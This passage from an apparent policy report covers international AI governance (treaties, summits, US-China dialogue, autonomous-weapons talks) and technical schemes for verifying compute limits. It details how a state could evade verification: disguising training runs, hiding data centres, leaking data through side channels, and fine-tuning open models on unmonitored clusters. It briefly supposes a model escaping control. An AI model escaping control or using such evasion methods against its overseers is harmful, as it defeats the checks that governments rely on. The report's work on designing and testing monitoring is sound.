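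Members promise that the use of AI will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The exemptions are wide, as Heron shows:

- While the Canadian developer is still training Heron, the treaty doesn't apply, unless the testing itself could interfere with somebody's rights.
- If the Canadian army uses Heron, the treaty doesn't apply, because national defence is outside its scope.
- If Canada's intelligence service uses Heron to protect national security, Canada need not apply the treaty.
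- If a private bank uses Heron, Canada can choose between applying the treaty's principles directly and taking other measures of its own.

The treaty would fully cover a government office that used Heron to decide benefit claims. This scope suits a human rights treaty, but it leaves out frontier training and military use, where much of the danger to other countries lies. Each member must set up its own oversight body and report to a conference of the members within two years of joining. The treaty provides for no inspectors or court.

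### From Bletchley to Delhi

The series of AI summits that Britain started in 2023 has produced only non-binding declarations, and nobody checks whether governments keep to them.

| Summit | Who joined | Who stayed out | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Most countries, which Britain had not invited | Serious risks from frontier models |
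| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | Few of those attending | Wider access to AI |

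Britain said that the Paris text was too vague about global governance and national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. Both countries declined to sign in Paris but later signed the Delhi declaration, which aimed to spread AI's benefits through voluntary projects. Governments have agreed most widely to texts that commit them to the least, although the United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration on AI's dangers.

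Companies made the promise that is easiest to check. At Seoul, 16 of them promised to publish, by the Paris summit, a framework stating which risks they would consider intolerable. Four more joined later. By March 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had issued theirs before Seoul, so the promise prompted nine at most. The eight companies without a framework included all three Chinese signatories.

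Nine new frameworks are a real change in conduct, though only on paper, and the Seoul promises are hard to enforce. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google denied breaking them, and no institution had the power to decide who was right.

### The United Nations and China's organisation

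In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI but may not prescribe policy. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every member state. The first session is set for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make rules. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to two. The United States had already told the Security Council that it rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

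That leaves the UN as a place to share information. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on AI's risks in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The General Assembly has also reached consensus on helping poorer countries use AI. In 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on building capacity, and each country co-sponsored the other's.

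China proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. It suggested Shanghai as the headquarters and said the aims were to share technology and align rules. The proposal included no inspectors and no limits on models. At a conference a year later, China announced partnerships with 28 nations, most in the Global South, Asia Times reported. Xi Jinping offered training programmes to developing countries at the same conference and presented China as the champion of open-source AI, according to Quartz (2026).

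For a country with few chips and engineers, training and free models may be worth more than a safety treaty. But the models will be free only as long as Beijing is willing to release them. Quartz also reported that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. Members that build their services on those models could end up in the same position as Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

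### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed military AI since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. The talks cover weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

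From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked under instructions to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Most governments went to the convention's review conference in Geneva that November hoping to begin treaty negotiations.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the proposed text through the week:

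1. At first, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted it within a year.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain. It later became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
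4. At about two on Saturday morning, members were considering a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" right to the end of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that Russia argued the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel as a third opponent. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

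The experts now have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to produce a text, and members will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The experts' task was previously to produce "elements of an instrument", and it is now to produce "an instrument". Russia and the United States can each still veto the outcome, so the conference has mostly postponed the dispute.

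Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules must look outside the convention. The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows that a majority exists. The Ottawa Treaty on landmines also began outside the convention. Most of the world gave up landmines under it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 five European members that border Russia decided to leave because they no longer wanted to go without landmines while Russia kept them. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could come under the same pressure.

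The largest powers have not accepted looser commitments either. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain endorsed a set of non-binding principles, but the United States and China did not.

### Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen

Nine months later, according to Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a principle for military AI. They had few earlier agreements or talks to build on. Their officials had held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No official AI dialogue then took place for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given the pace of AI development.

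The United States and China came to the Geneva talks with different aims. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as another way to steady relations, like earlier talks on climate, while the United States saw them as a way to manage a security risk.

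During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese account given in Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington put out no matching statement at the time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

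The US and China planned official talks on AI for mid-September, the first since Trump returned to office. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead them, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. During a state visit to Washington, Xi said at the White House on 24 September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The visit ended with agreement on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

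Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the United States announced its rule on Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres. The two leaders met three days later at a summit of Pacific economies. AsiaOne reported that Bessent afterwards told an American television channel they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

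The two governments describe these results differently. The American wording for September comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the Chinese wording comes from *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua. The sources for November are Bessent's interview and Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026).

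| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or "SI", which the White House says both sides agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue | On "risks and benefits related to SI", next meeting by November | On "AI-related risks and benefits", next round in November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Shenzhen | Humans "always be involved" in military decisions, and no autonomous AI in "major military actions" | Xi's call to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control |

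The difference in names is probably harmless while both governments mean AI in general. It would matter in a binding text, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could say the model involved fell far short of what researchers call superintelligence. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

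The gap in the last row is more serious. Xinhua's report of Xi's remarks on AI does not mention armed forces. China may well accept the principle, since it agreed to a similar one on nuclear weapons in Lima. But an American minister's interview is weak evidence of what China has promised, and Chinese officers can't follow a commitment that nobody has explained to them.

Other terms are also open:

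- **Incidents.** Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The cryptography weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December endangered people in both countries, but they were discoveries, and "incident" may cover only accidents and attacks.
- **Major military action.** A missile strike on a capital is clearly major. A swarm of drones that attacks trucks for a week may not be.
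- **Human involvement.** An officer who approves 1,000 targets in an hour is involved in every decision, for an average of 3.6 seconds each.
- **Cyberattacks.** Disabling a power grid could be a major military action, but nobody has said whether the principle applies to it.
- **The November round.** Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which leaves it unclear whether the leaders' meeting took the place of a working session between experts.

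Governments have solved the first of these problems before. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. A member must notify countries that could be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. Under an AI version, members might report the type of system, what it did, whether it was still running and which networks it had reached. They could leave out the model's design, which each side most wants to protect.

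A channel also needs somebody to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. An official who does answer a warning about AI may not be able to judge it. The Asia Society argues that in both countries the people who can test a frontier model are not the ones with authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience of testing models but can't stop a release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its results. China has several ministries with a claim to oversee AI but no clear equivalent of the American centre.

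The Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on this lack of technical staff with authority. That is hard to establish from one case, because a new American administration also took office in January 2025 and might have dropped even a well-staffed channel. Either way, the Asia Society's advice to start with dangers that both governments already recognise, such as biological misuse, still holds. American nuclear laboratories have run secret tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, so at least one side has relevant experience.

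### Carolina and Manchester

While Washington was preparing for Xi's visit, it was also leading the G20 towards the Carolina Principles, which call on each member to write its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". The same sentence allows for "engagement in international discussions", and a later clause supports "voluntary international cooperation". The text covers emerging technologies in general and does not mention AI by name. Much of its advice is about removing obstacles. G20 ministers say they aim to use existing laws where possible, limit new rules to gaps and weigh the drawbacks of delay when they consider a regulation.

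Britain's planned Manchester Compact starts from the dangers of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Burnham's four guardrails are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham has also offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute.

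| | Carolina Principles | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Ministers agreed in September 2026 | Britain proposed it in November 2026, for agreement in 2027 |
| Main worry | Rules that slow useful technology | AI that people can't control |
| Who sets the rules | Each country | Each country, within shared guardrails |
| Binding? | No | Undecided |
| Outside checks | None | Independent experts would check developers |

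The Compact and the Principles are compatible if the Compact consists of shared tests that each country may write into its own law. The Principles support international standards. A duty to admit independent experts, especially foreign ones, would be harder to reconcile with them. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain will need American agreement even for a voluntary text. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

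The first test comes in mid-December 2026, when G20 leaders meet in Miami. Britain's institute is due to publish details of new international standards before then. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the summit, but tariffs and a trade truce that is about to expire may leave them little time for AI. As host, the United States will have the most influence over the draft of the final statement, so any mention of the British standards would be some indication of Britain's chances in 2027.

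### What rivals will sign

The United States and China have accepted talks, alerts about accidents, help for poorer countries and human control over the most serious military decisions. None of these requires either country to give up chips, stop a training run or admit inspectors. A cautious government might also want them whatever its rival did. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so the Lima understanding can survive without inspections. It resembles the case in the game models where each side prefers restraint whatever the other does.

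Both governments have avoided commitments that would require them to give up a possible advantage. The November chip rule came between two friendly summits, and disputes over chips remained unresolved in Shenzhen, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

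In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because most require only slightly more than states would have done anyway. The Shenzhen understanding may be an example. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If "involved" in the understanding means no more than that, the United States was already complying before Trump and Xi met.

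The Seoul promises worked better, probably because they specified a document and a deadline, so outsiders could count who had delivered. Some of the clearest restraint in 2026 came from companies acting independently of any intergovernmental text. ABC News reported that in September, before the Washington summit, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were slowing their companies' AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and a company acting alone cannot prevent that.

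The incident channel is the American-Chinese agreement most likely to change what governments do. Neither country would normally tell its rival that one of its models had escaped control, so a prompt warning would be new behaviour. Each side could also check the other's compliance fairly easily, since a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its networks will know whether it received a warning.

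## How compliance could be checked across borders

A promise not to train a dangerous model is harder to check than a promise to report an incident, because secret training may have no effect outside the data centre. Suppose Canada and a rival state agree that nobody in either country may train a model with more than a certain amount of compute without running agreed safety tests first. Heron's developer trains its next model, Heron 2, in a data centre that Canada has declared. Canada, the prover, then has to show its rival, the verifier, that the training followed the agreement.

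### Two tasks, six layers

The verifier has to confirm that Canada's declared computing obeys the rules, and that Canada has no large undeclared computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide each task in two, which leaves the verifier with four questions:

1. Did the developer train Heron 2 in the way that Canada declared?
2. If so, did that training obey the rules? For example, did the model pass the required tests?
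3. Did the declared data centre do any other large job that Canada left out?
4. Does Canada have large data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it has not declared?

"Large" here means thousands of leading chips working for several months, so a university with a few dozen chips would have nothing to declare.

A well-informed cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching false answers to the first three questions but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheat will build a hidden data centre, and the chance of detection will be about 20%.

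Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle help to answer all four questions.

| Layer | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips sign a certificate stating which code and data produced Heron 2 | Attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | A device copies some of the traffic between servers, and the verifier's software compares it with the declared training | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
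| Physical sensors | A power meter shows that the chips used more electricity than the declared work needs | Too imprecise to catch small violations |
| Whistleblowers | An engineer who knows that Canada's declaration is false tells an inspector at a routine private meeting | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Two engineers give different accounts of what the servers did in March | Some people lie well |
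| National intelligence | A spy agency intercepts messages about an unreported data centre | Other countries can't easily check the agency's claim |

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, together they would catch it 98% of the time. In practice, they would sometimes fail together. For example, a closely watched team that never talks would defeat whistleblowing, interviews and spies at once. But such a team would have to be much smaller than usual. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that as AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people will know enough to expose a violation.

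Security features in the chips would show most clearly what the chips did, but they are the hardest to repair. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official rating. If a flaw lies in the chip itself, the owner may have to replace the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more research. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation.

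### A system for states that don't trust each other's chips

A rival state would not trust a Canadian device to report on Canada, and Canada would not want the rival's device near its models. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides in an arms treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way around this that uses mostly existing equipment. Cankaya works at MIRI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, and published the design as a draft for specialists to correct.

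The system relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone. At Heron 2's data centre, the system would work as follows:

1. Network taps sit on the cables between a group of servers and the outside world. They copy the traffic and compute a hash of each batch.
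2. The taps sign the hashes and send them to the verifier. A splitter in the optical fibre gives Canada an identical copy, so Canada can confirm that the message contains only hashes.
3. Canada stores the original traffic, with a record of what each part of it was for.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges Canada to produce the traffic behind them.
5. Canada loads that traffic into computers in a secure, isolated room at the same site. The room has at least three sets of computers. Canada trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each set checks that the traffic matches the hashes.
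6. Each set reruns the work, compares the result with the recorded one, and checks it against the rules.
7. If all the sets agree, the verdict leaves the room, and both governments receive it.

Suppose the developer secretly ran a forbidden model and recorded its answers as Heron 2's. If the verifier challenged one of those records, the computers in the room would run the same request through Heron 2 and get a different answer. Canada couldn't substitute a different record, because the substitute wouldn't match the hash. If Canada claimed to have lost the record, it would fail the check.

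Rerunning work exactly is difficult because AI chips round off numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. Two runs of the same work can therefore give slightly different results even if nobody cheated. Cankaya proposes that Canada record details such as how many requests the chips handled together, so that the computers in the room can repeat the same arithmetic.

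Training a model is also harder to monitor than using one to answer requests. Much of the traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster, on links too fast for cheap taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap for a data centre's outside connections. The tap is meant to stop anyone from smuggling out the results of secret work, but it can't directly stop the work. A state could therefore train a forbidden model inside the data centre, expel the inspectors and keep the model.

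Surprise memory checks would make it harder to hide a secret model on the servers. The verifier could require the servers to fill their memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A server that still held a secret model wouldn't have room for all the data. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group of servers this way would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for drives.

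### Keeping secrets in the building

The verifier normally receives only hashes and verdicts. Heron 2's weights, the developer's code and customers' messages never leave the site, even in encrypted form. A military data centre could use the same arrangement to show that it had obeyed a rule without revealing what its models were for.

Canada would still worry that the verifier's tap might hide stolen data in the timing or brightness of its light pulses. Canada's equipment would therefore receive each message and resend it as a new signal with different timing, which removes such patterns. The verifier would get a copy of the new signal to confirm that Canada hasn't changed the hashes. A computer in the secure room could also leak one bit of information by making a deliberate mistake, so the two sides would have to agree on how many mistakes to tolerate.

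The verifier has a similar worry about data leaving Canada's servers by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could hold such leaks below kilobits per second but not eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to copy. But the same leak could carry about 20 words of text a second, enough to use a forbidden model for a few important questions.

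Some information would probably leak even if everything worked. If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes shows how busy the data centre is. Daley feared that a monitor could use this kind of clue to infer a laboratory's schedule.

False alarms may be a bigger practical problem than leaks. If the computers ran a million checks a day and one in 100,000 failed because of a technical fault, the verifier would get ten false alarms every day. Treating each as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but routinely dismissing them would let a cheat blame real violations on technical faults. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses, starting with a request for clarification, followed by focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

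### What random checks can catch

Checking everything would be expensive, so the system depends on sampling. Suppose the verifier divides Canada's records into days and gives each day a 5% chance of selection. A secret training run lasts 60 days. The chance of missing all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%

By the compliance condition, that would deter any state that expected to gain less than 19 times what it stood to lose. The figure rests on several assumptions:

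- **Canada can't predict which days the verifier will choose, or change the records afterwards.** The hashes prevent changes, but the choice must be truly random.
- **A check always recognises a violation.** If it does so only half the time, the chance of detection falls to 78%.
- **The violation lasts 60 days.** With four times as many chips, the developer could finish in 15 days, and the chance would be 54%.
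- **The training happens at the declared site.** If it happens somewhere else, these checks have no chance of catching it.

Sampling smaller units reduces the amount of work that has to be rerun. Sixty days contain 1,440 hours, and giving each hour a 0.2% chance of selection also catches the secret run about 95% of the time. The computers in the room then rerun about three hours of work instead of three days. If the verifier also divides the records by group of servers, the developer can't avoid detection by using more chips to finish sooner, because four times as many chips leave four times as many records per day.

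Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing false reporting if one record in 1,000 is false, whether the data centre has a million records or a billion. If only one record in a million is false, the same checks have about a 0.3% chance of exposing it. Sampling is therefore well suited to catching a long training run, but would probably miss a single request for help with a pathogen.

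### What is possible now

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool money and chips for a shared project. They judge that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. This verdict rests on the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve rapidly, and that treaties cover even secret military uses.

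Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They think states could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to, although most of the methods the paper reviews need years of research. Their optimism depends largely on governments letting inspectors into data centres, where people can do some of the work that technology can't do yet.

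| What the verifier wants to know | Technology that could help | How ready it is | What people could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the chips still in the declared building? | Chips that prove their location by how quickly they answer distant servers | Needs better protection against tampering | Count the chips and install cameras |
| Is the data centre training a large model? | Secure processors that compare each chip's memory with the declared work | One version might take less than two years | Limit the links between groups of chips, and inspect them |
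| Did the safety tests use the real model? | Confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on data that neither side can see | On sale, but perhaps not secure against a powerful state | Guard a separate set of computers jointly and run the tests there |

Limiting the links between chips works because chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip that answers text requests sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code. A data centre with this limit could still serve customers, but its owner could no longer use it to train large models.

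Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about confidential computing, because some leading chips already have it and states could start using it quickly. Their alternative is to attach new devices to the network, as Cankaya proposes. They think engineers might build and install these devices after several months of focused work, whereas a new security feature inside the chips would take years to spread.

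Harack and colleagues also differ from Cankaya about where to examine secret data. They want the two sides to build a neutral data centre together, which would mean sending Canada's secrets there. Cankaya prefers a room in each data centre, so that no data has to leave the site, but each room adds a place where the verifier's computers handle Canada's models.

All of these designs still need inspectors. Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect all the equipment and then monitor it continuously, and Cankaya's design needs guards, cameras and random inspections. The technology mainly reduces what inspectors have to see. A government that refuses all visits can't use the technology to prove much. The two reports broadly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because Scher is an author of both.

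### Hidden data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and finds that they give more attention to monitoring known sites than to finding hidden ones. It argues that finding hidden sites will be the first part of the system to fail as the computing needed for dangerous models falls.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of its size. Analysts can usually find such a site in satellite images if nobody has disguised it, but smaller sites are hard to distinguish from other buildings. The times in this table assume, as before, that chips average 40% of their top speed.

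| Hidden site | What is visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 79 years |

The main rule in MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ operations, which a violator could exceed with one container. A limit of 10²⁶ is much easier to enforce, because only a large site could exceed it in a reasonable time. But a state might be able to disguise even a large data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites than these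 estimates imply, because the estimates rest on public research.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for the buildings that house them. An agency could record each new chip at the factory, then check samples of the recorded chips until their owners destroy them. This is feasible because few factories make advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory used with them. If the tracking worked, anyone cheating could fill a hidden site only with chips that were already unaccounted for when the agreement began.

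Many AI chips may be unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million untraced. The median estimate is that smuggled chips in China are equivalent to 660,000 H100s, enough to fill six sites of 100,000 each. An agreement might therefore have to begin with an amnesty for owners who declare smuggled chips, which Washington would find hard to accept.

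### Rented computers and military sites

The original Heron was trained in Malaysia. If Malaysia hasn't joined the agreement, Canada's rival has no right to install a tap in the data centre there. Canada has jurisdiction over its own companies, so it could forbid them to rent from any data centre without taps. A developer could still rent through a foreign company or, as under the American chip rule, split the job among several operators. Somebody would have to combine the operators' customer records to notice the split.

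Baker and colleagues therefore want every state that hosts large data centres to take part, and suggest using export controls to keep chips in countries that cooperate. They also discuss who is to blame for a violation, which a cloud company or host government can usually notice before a foreign verifier does. Suspicion falls on the customer if Malaysia reports the violation promptly, but Malaysia itself may be complicit if it says nothing.

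An exemption for military data centres would give a state an obvious place to do forbidden training. Without one, inspectors would have to enter some of the most secret buildings in the country. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in containers, which both sides could inspect and fit with monitoring equipment before the military moved them to an undisclosed location. They also advise governments to keep AI computers away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors can examine the computers without seeing the rest.

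Compliance is even harder to check for weapons. A drone carries its own model, its owner can change the software after an inspection, and a thorough inspection could reveal how to defeat it. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of work. One such rule would be the principle Bessent described after Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved in military decisions.

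### Open-weight models and small training runs

The agreement could ban the publication of dangerous models, and that rule would be easy to check because anyone can see when a model is published. Once a model is published, its copies can run on far fewer chips than Baker and colleagues set out to cover. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring all its use there, which is possible only if nobody has released or stolen the weights.

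Published models also make cheating easier. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and these are too slow to train a banned model from scratch. But the draft sets a limit ten times lower for further training of an existing model, and 16 H100s would reach it in six months. Someone who downloaded a strong model could therefore break the rule using an unmonitored cluster.

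Lowering the limits wouldn't solve this. Sensors have margins of error, and a small job can go undetected within them. Inspectors would also have to visit universities, hospitals and perhaps people with powerful gaming computers. Baker and colleagues see restricting checks to large-scale computing partly as a protection against government overreach, though they accept that small uses of a frontier model can be dangerous.

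### How compute thresholds wear out

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Suppose that a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ operations when an agreement begins, and that the gain continues at that rate:

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
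|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

After about seven months, the cheat needs fewer than 10,000 chips and is much harder to spot from above. After a little more than three years, the chips needed fit in one container. Faster chips would shorten these times. But efficiency may not improve equally for every AI ability, and a cheat can't use methods that others have kept secret. The number of chips needed could therefore fall more slowly.

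Thresholds in existing laws already have this problem. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty that adopted California's threshold would have missed them. A threshold ten times lower, like the EU's, would delay the problem by about 15 months at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimate. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high, so a verifier relying on such estimates could accuse an honest state of exceeding the limit.

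An agreement could lower its threshold every year, but it would then cover more companies and need more inspectors. It could instead rely on tests of what models can do, though inspectors would first have to know that a model existed. Baker and colleagues see the purpose of any such system as supervising the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before others catch up. They don't expect it to keep a given ability out of reach forever.

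Limits on computing may also slow improvements in methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to try out new ideas. An agreement that restricted large experiments as well as large training runs could therefore keep its threshold effective for longer, but it would also hold back useful research.

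## Tests of verification methods on real hardware

Before relying on any of these methods, Canada's rival would want to know how they perform on real chips whose owner is trying to hide something. Researchers ran the first substantial tests of this kind in 2026. Most check whether a chip is training a model or only running a finished one to answer requests, which is called inference. Many proposed agreements would restrict training and leave most inference alone.

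### Why an earlier 95% result does not carry over

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites earlier work in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The software used readings that cloud companies can easily collect, such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips are.

The people running those jobs had no reason to disguise them, so the software learned what ordinary training looks like. A state that wants to hide its training will try to disguise it as other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained their first classifier, a program that sorts workloads into types, only on undisguised workloads. It sorted new undisguised workloads correctly 97.6% of the time. Its detection rate for disguised training runs ranged from 6% to 96% in a first set, depending on the disguise,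 and from 0% to 91% in a second.

When a cloud company monitors its customers, the company controls the computers that produce the readings. A state with its own data centre controls those computers itself, so it could send the verifier false readings.

### Readings from the chips

Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, then tried to build a classifier that could recognize training even when it was disguised. They made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips working together. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, 421 of them disguised. The rest were inference or other jobs, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers recorded nine routine readings every second, including temperature, memory use and power draw. None of these reveals a model's weights or training data.

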